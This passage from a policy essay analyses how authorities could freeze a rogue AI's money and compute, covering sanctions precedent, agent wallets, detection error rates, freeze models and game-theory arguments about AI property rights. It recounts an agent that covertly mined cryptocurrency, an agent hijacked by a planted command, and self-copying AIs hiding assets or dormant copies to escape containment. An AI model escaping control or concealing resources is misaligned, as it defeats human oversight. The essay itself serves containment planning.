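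Someone must then have the authority to name the target, in practice by publishing a list of accounts and addresses. Investigators would first have to connect those accounts and addresses to the AI. The list would also need constant updating, because stolen money now moves within minutes. Banks and issuers could not check every entry at that speed, so they would have to trust the authority that published it. An attacker who gained control of the list could therefore get anyone's assets frozen.

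Custodians need legal protection to act on such a list. IEEPA shields people who comply with it in good faith, but only in American courts. Euroclear obeyed European law when it froze Russia's reserves, and Russia's central bank still sued it in Moscow for about €200 billion. *Belgium Trends and Developments* (Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues, 2026) puts known investor claims against states over the Russia sanctions at around $62 billion. Governments could agree in advance to share the cost of wrongful freezes and to refuse to enforce foreign judgments against custodians who followed the list. Belgium's demand for guarantees in 2025 suggests that such an agreement would be hard to negotiate once billions were at stake.

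The banks in the payoff example should also all act at the same moment. Otherwise the first refusal warns the AI, which can move its money to the other banks, and those still serving it earn more with each refusal. The authority would therefore send the list privately, have everyone freeze the assets at an agreed minute, and announce it afterwards. Western governments had the advantage of closed markets when they froze Russia's reserves over a weekend. Blockchains never close, so issuers and exchanges would need staff or software ready at any hour. Every additional participant raises the risk of a leak, which is a reason to start with the few institutions that hold most of the money.

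People whose assets are frozen by mistake need a quick way to appeal. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that national authorities may release securities belonging to customers whose only connection to the target was using Russia's central depository. Ostrovskis and colleagues note that complaints about delays in these releases go to the national courts. After a freeze on an AI, the first appeals would probably come from suppliers waiting for payment and from companies whose AI agents had been mistaken for the target. Nobody could appear in court for the AI. If no human claimed the money, a judge would hear only the government's evidence that the accounts belonged to a rogue AI, unless the court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side.

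## What could an AI own, and how would anyone find it?

A bank can freeze a rogue AI's account only after someone identifies the account, and no account will be in the AI's name because an AI has no legal capacity to own property. Its wealth would be held in the name of a person or company, or at a blockchain address with no name attached.

### Who would hold the money, and who could refuse it

Suppose an AI earns $50,000 by writing software and asks a freelancer to collect the payment in their own bank account. The bank sees an ordinary customer, though it could refuse the payment if it had a reason to. The freelancer could also keep the money, and the AI could not sue to get it back. An AI that keeps its savings with people has to rely on their honesty or pay them enough to stay loyal.

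A company can own property and go to court in its own name, whoever makes its decisions. Its bank could refuse to process its payments, and the state that registered it could dissolve it.

A program that has the only copy of a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can move the coins, no matter who a court says owns them.

| Where the wealth sits | Owner on paper | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A person's bank account | That person | The person, the bank, sellers |
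| A company's bank account | The company | Any human managers, the bank, the state that registered it, sellers |
| A wallet run by a payments firm | The customer who opened it | The firm, the stablecoin issuer, sellers |
| An address whose key only the AI has | Unclear | The stablecoin issuer, validators, exchanges, sellers |

The people involved may not know they are helping an AI. An employee might open an account for a manager they know only by email, and a developer might keep paying for servers that an escaped copy of its model is using.

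Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal capacity. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have done so since 2022, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which also listed bills in several other states. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth, though The Regulatory Review still listed its bill as pending in June. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also bar them from owning assets, according to Miller (2025), in *Ohio bill would prohibit AI from being declared a person, owning assets*. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September 2026, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The proposal would also prevent people from using an AI to shield themselves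 from criminal liability.

Critics call these laws premature, and some writers would rather grant AIs property rights. The laws forbid an AI to own money, but they would do little to help a bank discover which of its customers is holding money for one.

### Could a company run without people?

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a limited liability company (LLC) by itself. An LLC is a common type of business whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in a private contract.

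Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, imagines a founder who writes a contract committing their company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then leaves, and the company has no members. It can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program controls it without being a legal person. The program need not be very intelligent, and one of Bayern's examples is an online broker of cloud computing.

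The lawyer Matt Scherer replied that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. By Bayern's account, Scherer thinks the idea strays too far from what legislators intended. Bayern answers that two companies could be each other's members, so that each would still have one. He adds that one permissive state would be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it.

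The outcome of this dispute may not matter much for a rogue AI. As Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explains, everyone accepts that an LLC can have one member, so one cooperating human could authorise software to run it. Lawyers are also exploring ways for people and software to share control. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that students at a New York law clinic considered whether an AI could manage a Wyoming company or hold a stake in it alongside human members.

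Bayern accepts that such a company would still have to obey regulators and that a state could seek to dissolve it. The company would also need a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks Bayern is right about the law and finds the result alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that a company would let an algorithm trade and build up wealth behind a corporate identity. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because an algorithm has no body to arrest and does not fear punishment. Governments would struggle to respond, since companies can easily move their registration and most American states did not ask who controlled the companies they registered.

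Congress tried to fix the last problem in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. But the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, so LoPucki's complaint still largely holds. American banks are stricter, and must generally identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it. A company run by software would need someone willing to be named as that human, and that person could later talk to investigators. Creating a blockchain address requires no such check.

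### What agents already hold

The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) recounts how the chatbot received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT in 2024, and how its promotion of the coin raised the value of its holdings to over $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet, though people often described the chatbot as a millionaire.

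Companies now offer wallets for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many agents pay through x402, a standard that the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests data from a website, and the site returns a price, an address and a list of the coins it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment, the blockchain settles it, and the site releases the data. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no human has to approve the purchase.

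*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis showing that agents had made more than 138 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by September 2026. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) counts more than 165 million x402 payments across all chains, worth over $50 million. About 87% of payments were for ten cents or less. If that share holds on every chain, those small payments total at most about $14 million, and a much smaller number of larger payments make up the rest.

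The biggest category of spending through x402 is access to AI models, so agents are already buying a kind of computing that a rogue AI might want. But the market averaged only about $3 million a month over its first 16 months, so an AI that spent $2 million a month there would have been hard to miss.

Issuers can also freeze nearly all of this money. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that 98.8% of agent payments use USDC, which Circle issues. A rogue AI could use a different coin, but fewer sellers would accept it.

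Agents also lose money. Marino and Juels describe one called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of an intended $100 tip. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a command.

Those agents had received their money from people, but an agent called ROME took resources that nobody had offered it. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who were training ROME, learned from security alerts that it had opened a hidden network connection and used their processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which was part of its task. There is no sign that it spent any coins.

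According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a log of the outside computers an agent contacts might have exposed the connection, but only if the agent had connected through a tool that keeps such a log. Even then, the log would probably have missed the mining. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026), who campaigns for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, treats the incident as proof that rogue AI has arrived. That goes too far, since the agent was still running on Alibaba's own machines. But Krueger also complains that no law required Alibaba to disclose what had happened, and a bank cannot look for an AI's money if the developer keeps quiet about the escape.

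### Does a wallet make an AI independent?

Marino and Juels argue that giving an agent cryptocurrency creates harms that do not arise when the agent uses ordinary money. They imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a pyramid scheme and launches it as a program on a blockchain.

Nobody can easily alter or remove that program, so it may keep collecting money from victims after someone shuts down the agent. Marino and Juels call this harm "autonomy". They use "anonymity" for the difficulty of tracing the scheme to the agent that wrote it, or of knowing how many similar schemes other agents are running. "Automaticity" means that a blockchain program can guarantee payment once a job is done, so people may work for an agent they have no reason to trust. Marino and Juels would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its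 own right, because money helps with almost any goal, including renting computers for more copies of the agent.

Past freezes and rollbacks weaken the claim about autonomy. Tether alone has frozen billions of dollars' worth of its coins, and the operators of several smaller chains have taken coins back from thieves. Marino and Juels concede much of this in a section on opposing views. They also respond to the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by a new culprit, arguing that agents can multiply quickly and may seek money for purposes nobody gave them. Their point about anonymity is stronger, because an issuer has no reason to freeze an address that nobody suspects.

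*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. It distinguishes acting on one's own judgement from being able to resist interference or shutdown, and a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human each time, but an ordinary bank could arrange that too, and an administrator can still switch off the server the agent runs on.

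The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and Ari Juels is an author of both. An administrator can switch off an agent only if they know it is on their server and want it gone. If the agent has copied itself to rented machines, the administrator of those machines sees a paying customer. A wallet matters most in that situation, because the agent needs it to pay the rent.

Allen and colleagues take the possibility of "unstoppable" agents seriously. They cite tests in which AI models could copy themselves on the same machine but could not complete the process on outside servers, where identity checks were one of the main obstacles. The tests date from 2025 and newer models are far more capable, so the results offer little reassurance about what models can do now. But they suggest that server companies can hinder an AI by checking their customers' identities.

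According to the survey, it is also unclear whom prosecutors could charge if no human directs an agent's payments. American financial rules mostly apply to businesses that exchange or transmit money for others, and prosecutors look for the person operating the service.

### Whose account is it?

An account that serves a rogue AI may look like any other. Marino and Juels make a similar point about blockchains, where no one can tell whether a user is a machine. Payment at machine speed and at all hours is weak evidence, because companies have used trading software for decades and now run AI agents as well. Even if investigators proved that software controls an account, they would still need to know whether anyone still controls the software, and payment records don't show that.

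Public registries might help honest companies identify their AI agents. But Allen and colleagues point out that an agent's listing consists largely of claims it makes about itself, and a rogue AI could stay off the registry.

Officials would face the same uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025, with different participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

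In the first half, the players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would regard it as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both. They asked for a reliable way to find an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

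The exercise concerned a cyberattack, but a similar dilemma could arise over money. If investigators find $200 million moving between shell companies, it could belong to a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an AI. Freezing it might start a diplomatic crisis with a foreign government if the money belonged to its intelligence service, but might require that government's help if it did not. Suspending the transfers for a few days would be the closest equivalent to the players' no-regret steps, since the authorities could reverse it if they had guessed wrong.

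The results are only suggestive. The four groups had about 50 members in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The players also never had to identify the culprit, which they considered the most important problem, because the organisers revealed the answer halfway through.

### What a 99% accurate detector would flag

Banks and exchanges might try to find the AI's accounts with a screening program. Suppose a payments company has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 hold money for a rogue AI. Its program flags 99% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's.

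It flags 990 of the AI's accounts, and it also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000, which is 999,990 innocent ones. The share of flagged accounts that belong to the AI is

990 ÷ (990 + 999,990) = 0.1%.

Only about one in a thousand of the accounts the program flags belongs to the AI. The program is good at telling the AI's accounts from innocent ones, but the AI's are so rare that even a small error rate on the innocent accounts produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000.

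If the company froze every flagged account, about a million customers would lose access to their money, and Tether's record of wrongful freezes suggests that some would wait more than a year to get it back. Checking the accounts by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take 250 people a year, and the AI would keep spending during that time.

A second test can reduce the errors only if its errors differ from those of the first. Starting from a lead works better. Suppose the developer knows one address the AI used before it escaped, and investigators find 10,000 accounts that have exchanged money with that address, 500 of which are the AI's.

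| Accounts screened | The AI's accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million, one test | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| All 100 million, two independent tests | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 linked to a known address, one test | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The table's assumption that the two tests are independent is optimistic. If one test flags a legitimate trading program, the other probably will too, so the real number of innocent accounts flagged by both would be higher than 10,000.

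With the lead, the same program flags 590 accounts, which a small team could check in a few days. The search would still miss half of the AI's 1,000 accounts, because they had never exchanged money with the known address. Many of the missed accounts could belong to people who don't know whose money they are holding.

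## Would losing its money contain a rogue AI?

If investigators have found most of a rogue AI's accounts, and the banks and stablecoin issuers are ready to freeze them, how much the AI loses depends on which assets it holds. The loss will constrain the AI more if it still has to pay for computing power.

### How much a freeze would take

An AI that owns several kinds of asset will lose a different share of each. Its total loss is

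share denied = sum over assets of weight × reach × (1 − escape) × (1 − re-entry),

where the weight is the asset's share of the AI's total wealth, and each asset has its own reach, escape and re-entry.

An AI might hold 30% of its wealth in bank deposits, 30% in stablecoins, 25% in bitcoin for which only it has the keys, and 15% in prepaid computing time. This example assumes that it never recovers anything, so re-entry is zero. If the banks can freeze 80% of the deposits, but the AI moves a fifth of that before they act, the freeze takes 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 19.2% of its wealth.

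| Asset | Weight | Reach | Escape, fast response | Wealth denied | Escape, slow response | Wealth denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 30% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 19.2% | 0.6 | 9.6% |
| Stablecoins | 30% | 0.8 | 0.41 | 14.2% | 0.883 | 2.8% |
| Self-held bitcoin | 25% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.9 | 0.3% |
| Prepaid computing | 15% | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 42% | | about 20% |

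If everyone acted instantly, the AI would still lose only 58% of its wealth, mainly because so little of the bitcoin is within reach.

Only the two stablecoin escape figures come from measurements. They are Bitquery's figures for Ethereum addresses that Tether froze within a week of their first payment and for those it froze after more than six months, and they count ordinary spending as escape. Using Bitquery's Tron figures instead would lower the totals to about 35% and 18%. The table's other inputs are assumptions, as is zero re-entry, which looks optimistic given India's experience with cancelled banknotes.

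The assumed reach is also generous, because the AI's accounts would be in other people's names. If investigators found half as many, reach would fall to 0.4 for deposits and stablecoins, and even the fast response would take only about 25%.

Prepaid computing makes up 15% of the AI's wealth but more than a third of what it loses in the slow response. This is because the AI can't easily move unused server time to another provider, whereas it can send a stablecoin to a new address in seconds. Assuming that none of the prepaid computing escapes is a little optimistic, since the AI keeps using the servers while the provider decides what to do.

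### One loss only delays the AI

Suppose the AI has $10 million and doubles its wealth every three months. A 42% loss leaves it with $5.8 million, and it is back to $10 million after about 2.4 months. In general,

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)).

Losing 20% of its money sets the AI back about one month. Losing 95%, far more than any response in the table would take, sets it back about 13 months, because it has to double its money a little over four times to recover.

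If banks, customers and server companies keep refusing to trade with the AI, its wealth will grow more slowly. It might double every six months, for example, instead of every three.

| What happens to an AI with $10 million | Wealth after one year | Wealth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $160 million | $2.6 billion |
| It loses 42% once | $93 million | $1.5 billion |
| It loses 95% once | $8 million | $128 million |
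| Its doubling time rises to six months | $40 million | $160 million |

The standing refusal would leave the AI with less money than the 42% loss within five months, and less than the 95% loss after about 26 months. Authorities could also stop the AI's wealth from growing by repeating the 42% freeze every 2.4 months, but investigators would have to find new accounts each time, and the AI would probably hide them better.

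Providers that refuse to rent processors to a rogue AI can slow its growth by reducing its profit. Suppose the AI earns $1.20 from each hour it runs on a processor and rents that hour for $1. It can spend the other 20 cents on renting more processors. If the large providers refuse to serve it and a less scrupulous one charges $1.20, its growth stops, even though it still has all its savings. Russian importers faced a milder version of this problem in 2024.

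Nobody knows how fast a rogue AI's wealth would grow, and it may take much longer than three months to double. Companies that run similar models legally would compete for the same customers, and they buy computing power in bulk. Competition could push a rogue AI's profit close to zero before anyone refused to do business with it, and then even a small rise in its costs would shrink its wealth.

A standing refusal requires every seller to keep checking its customers for as long as the AI might still exist. A freeze affects fewer people and may be over in weeks.

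The delay calculation also assumes that the AI can pay its next bill. If it owes $6 million for next month's servers and earns nothing in the meantime, a 42% loss that leaves it with $5.8 million puts it $200,000 short, and the provider may switch everything off. The AI could avoid this by giving up most of its servers. If one copy needs 20 servers with eight processors each, at $1 per processor per hour, it costs about $117,000 a month to run, so $5.8 million would keep a single copy running for four years. A freeze is therefore much better at stopping an AI from multiplying than at shutting down its last copy.

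### Hardware, theft and human helpers

An AI that owns its processors has much smaller bills. If each of the 20 servers draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, power for one copy costs about $15,000 a month, an eighth of the rent. The AI would still need a building, cooling and someone to replace broken parts, but freezing its money after it has bought the servers would be too late.

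An AI that steals computing power doesn't need money to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Keeping control of a hijacked data centre for months is a different task, because the owner of expensive processors could be renting them out and so has good reason to notice when someone else is using them.

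Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, and many owners hardly check their machines. A rogue AI may therefore find it easier to run many weak copies on stolen computing power than a few strong ones.

People can also keep an AI running with their own money. They might do so for profit, out of sympathy, or because they mistake the AI for a human employer. A paid helper will probably leave when the payments stop, but a sympathiser may not, and a government that wants the AI's skills could support it indefinitely. To cut off that support, authorities would have to act against the helpers, who have legal rights and may have broken no law.

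### What the AI knows

A rogue AI's most valuable possession may be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine a company that spends $1 trillion training an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The AI escapes with a copy of its weights. It has far less money than the company, but a rival might pay a great deal for the weights.

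Xu and Shulman compare the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and knowledge of its trading strategies. The $100 million is only 0.01% of the fund's money, but if the fund's value comes from its strategies, the employee may leave with closer to 10% of its total worth.

According to the essay, the employee would take 13 years to catch up without the strategies, but that is right only if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. One reader pointed out that it would take nearly two centuries if the employee earned ordinary investment returns of 10% a year and the fund earned 5%.

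To price the weights, the essay assumes that a monopoly on the AI's services is worth one to three times the cost of training it. A second seller halves the available profit, and the rival wins between 10% and 50% of the market. Xu and Shulman conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival. The lower figure follows from their assumptions:

$1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion.

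But their highest assumptions give $3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion, so the upper figure seems to leave out the halving.

The price could be far below either figure. Ben Pace noted in a comment on the essay that two sellers can undercut each other until hardly any profit is left, and Xu agreed that the effect of a second seller was uncertain. A buyer might also fear prosecution or distrust anything a rogue AI offered. But a thousandth of the lowest estimate is still $50 million, five times the wealth of the AI in the earlier example.

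Authorities could freeze the payment if they found it, but the AI would still have its weights and could sell them again. It could also ask for processors instead of money. To stop such a sale, governments would have to deter the buyer, who may be a large company with a lot to lose.

Other readers thought comparing resources was the wrong approach. Donald Hobson, replying to Xu and Shulman, argued that an AI could sabotage a richer opponent or secretly use that opponent's assets for itself. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the example of the conquistadors Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated empires that had far more people and wealth. Both arguments depend on the AI having some decisive advantage over its opponents, such as an ability to manipulate generals, that lets it do without money. An AI that earns $50 an hour writing adequate software would probably still need a bank account.

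### Can sellers keep computing power from a rogue AI?

An AI without hardware, loyal helpers or the skill to steal needs someone to rent or sell it processors. Several AI researchers argued online in 2024 about whether it could get them, in response to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Segerie (2024) worried about AIs that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. If a processor costs $1 an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for more and more copies. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought people couldn't get rid of them all, because a single surviving copy could spread again.

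Richard Ngo replied that such an AI would live on the fringes of society while people tried to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as quickly as the leading AI companies despite having far less computing power. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. It would also become easier to detect as it ran more copies.

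Ryan Greenblatt doubted that legal sales would be easy to block, since governments would have to control who buys or rents any server with eight high-end processors. Hjalmar Wijk added that many such processors were already in private hands and untracked, that some sellers barely checked their customers, and that some countries might keep their rules lax to attract business. Another participant reported renting three of these servers the previous week without any identity check.

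Wijk nevertheless accepted that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the processor supply, and that their position would get worse as governments tightened control of new chips. Wijk claimed only that shutting down every copy might be very difficult. Ngo was mainly asking whether rogue AIs could become powerful enough to matter, and limiting their growth might be enough to prevent that.

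Greenblatt argued that if governments slowed down the AI companies for safety reasons, a rogue AI that kept improving could catch up with them. Ngo answered that countries able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict rogue AIs severely. Greenblatt thought this would reduce the risk without removing it, because cutting off rogue AIs completely might be considerably harder than slowing down a few known companies.

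The argument is more than two years old, and models have become much more capable since. More capable models are better at earning money and passing as legitimate customers, but sellers can also use them to screen customers. Ngo's view is more plausible for the newest processors, which come from few manufacturers and mostly go to large buyers, than for older ones that people can resell privately.

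### What this means for companies that rent out processors

A company that rents out processors can refuse to serve a rogue AI, whatever it pays with. Even bitcoin is of little use to an AI that wants servers if no company will rent to it. These companies could therefore make up for much of the low reach shown in the table, as long as they knew which customer was the AI.

Server companies can see how many processors a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them, while a bank sees only the payment. These signs are ambiguous, because legitimate AI companies use servers in much the same way. But a server company warned by the AI's developer would have a much better chance than a bank of finding the right customer.

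Providers that refuse to serve a rogue AI would also need legal authority to hold its unused balance, because the AI could use a refund to rent from another provider. They could pause a suspended customer's servers and keep the data on them, which would preserve evidence and let them restore service if the suspension was a mistake.

Such mistakes could do more harm than wrongly freezing a bank account. A hospital whose servers stop may be unable to see its patients' records, even if it has plenty of money. Providers could limit the damage by checking only customers who ask to rent large numbers of processors. These checks would miss a single small copy of an AI, but they would make it harder for the AI to grow.

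Smaller companies would be tempted to take the business that the largest providers refused. Some would not know who was using their processors, because they had rented them to a reseller. Governments could require resellers to identify their customers and could track high-end chips as they track materials for nuclear weapons.

### Where finance fits among emergency plans

Money gets little attention in the main proposals for responding to a rogue AI. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government.

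One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, since ordinary buildings provide some protection. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

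Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disrupt the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But a capable AI could probably manage without website names. According to Vermeer, there are too many cables, exchange points and satellites to physically disconnect the whole internet in time.

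The remaining measure is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue AI or use up the processors it needs. These programs do not exist yet, and they could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on preventing the emergency.

Vermeer deliberately considered only technical measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and worldwide. A freeze on an AI's money wouldn't meet these criteria, because it needs banks and issuers in many countries, so its absence from the list is no evidence against it. A freeze would do far less damage than any of the three measures, so authorities could try it much earlier.

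Authorities would have to try freezing the AI's assets before shutting down the internet. A shutdown would stop most electronic payments, including the AI's, but it would also cut the connections that banks, stablecoin issuers and investigators need to carry out a freeze.

Gruetzemacher's list of five infrastructures to target also omits money. The paper mentions finance mostly as something that could go wrong. One of its examples of accidental loss of control is groups of AI systems draining the money available in financial markets before people can intervene. The paper also cites the automatic trading halts on American stock exchanges as a model for "circuit breakers", which stop a runaway process so that people can investigate.

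Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps against an AI that deliberately resists, and keeping each step in place until the threat is gone. The mildest class of response includes closer monitoring and isolating individual systems. The next includes cutting off networks and computing power more widely, and the most severe includes shutting down electricity, which could affect billions of people. Freezing particular accounts would fit in the mildest class because it leaves this infrastructure running, while suspending every payment in a country would belong in a much more severe class.

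The paper also warns that a rogue AI could survive containment by leaving dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices, ready to restart once people relax the restrictions. A copy that still had the key to some bitcoin could rent servers as soon as providers accepted its money again. Authorities who had cut off all the AI's assets except the bitcoin would have a reason to keep watching those addresses long after the AI seemed to be gone.

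### Which AIs need money most?

A less capable AI is less likely to have much money to lose. A weak one might copy itself to a rented server but fail to earn enough to keep it. It would shut down when the bill came due unless a person was paying, in which case the obvious step is to stop that person. Gruetzemacher also describes a more troublesome possibility, a "swarm" of fairly simple agents spread across cloud services and people's own devices. Agents running on hijacked home computers pay no rent, so a freeze would not affect them.

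Money is most likely to be the main limit on an AI of middling ability. Such a system can earn money, perhaps by writing software or running scams, and can rent servers under someone else's name. But it cannot reliably steal large amounts of computing power or keep a data centre running by itself. Freezing its money would force it to shrink, and if providers and customers then keep refusing to deal with it, it may never grow back. Together, these measures could contain it fairly well, although a single copy might survive somewhere.

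This middle range may be narrow. Programming and hacking skills tend to improve together, so an AI that can earn a good income from programming may soon be able to steal what it needs. Its ability to run physical equipment could lag behind, which would keep it dependent on other people's data centres for longer. Whether it paid for computing time or stole it would then depend on how well the owners protected their machines.

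A highly capable AI that has had time to establish itself would have many ways to replace lost money. The AI Vermeer has in mind can survive without human maintenance and already controls important systems. Freezing its accounts might delay a purchase or make some hired helpers leave, but would not stop the machines the AI already controls.

The same AI might need money badly just after its escape. Gruetzemacher calls this the "self-exfiltration window", the short period when a capable system is independent but has not yet spread to enough machines to be safe. It still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. If it also has to rent its first servers, a quick freeze of its funds or a refusal by one provider could harm it more than losing a fortune a year later.

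Authorities would have to act within days or even hours to use that window. Tether and Circle acted that quickly after the theft from Binance in October 2026, but the exchange could see that billions of dollars were missing. An AI developer may not notice that its model has copied itself elsewhere, because the developer still has the original.

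## Does the threat of expropriation make AI systems more dangerous?

An AI that expects people to take its money has reason to hide it or quickly spend it on hardware. It might also attack first, in which case a well-known plan to strip AIs of their assets could help cause the emergency that the plan's designers feared.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the threat of expropriation makes AI systems more dangerous. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and conclude that advanced AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue.

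### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that have goals of their own and are roughly as capable as people. Such an AI could do great harm but could not be sure of winning a war. Under current law, it belongs to the company that built it, which may delete it, retrain it or keep everything it earns.

In their model, humans "attack" by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently disabling or destroying humanity. Either side can instead ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

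| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get a combined 2,000, when they would have gotten 6,000 if both ignored each other. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the ten banks deciding whether to serve a rogue AI.

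The model's numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumption that striking first gives an advantage. If an AI's attack would probably fail, it could do better by ignoring humans, and the dilemma would disappear. The model also treats all humans as one player, but a company that retires a faulty program is not usually deciding on humanity's behalf to go to war.

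In Salib and Goldstein's model, threatening the AI with punishment achieves nothing, because it already expects to lose everything. They also test a promise to treat AIs less harshly while still making them work for people. The AI must get more than 1,000 points to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A split of 1,500 and 3,500 works if there are 5,000 points to share, but no split works if there are only 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every point it receives leaves humans with one fewer.

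### How trade changes the game

The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and whoever broke the agreement would owe damages. The AI would need property rights too, since a contract is worth little to it if someone can confiscate the payment.

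In the model, each such exchange gives both sides 3 points, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

This calculation ignores the chance that trade ends early. Salib and Goldstein think that allowing for the future being worth less would generally just mean more rounds, but that holds only if the chance of an early end is tiny. If each exchange has a chance *q* of being the last, the expected total is

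3 ÷ *q*,

which exceeds 5,000 only when *q* is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, trade could have up to about a 20% chance of ending within a year. With one a month, the limit is under 1%. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within the year would fail either test.

Even when trade is worth more, attacking remains the best response to an attack. Each side will trade only if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10,000 points to each side, and the AI thinks there is a probability *p* that humans will trade and not attack. It should trade if

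10,000*p* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be above about 17%. If trade is worth only 6,000, *p* must be above 50%. Arbitrary seizures would lower *p* for every AI that learned of them, including those that had done nothing wrong.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But those Israelis also had families and homes to protect, so the result is only weak evidence about machines.

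### Why other states leave Alaska alone

Salib and Goldstein's argument works only if people have something to sell that AIs want. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs might respect human property even if people did no useful work and lived off their investments.

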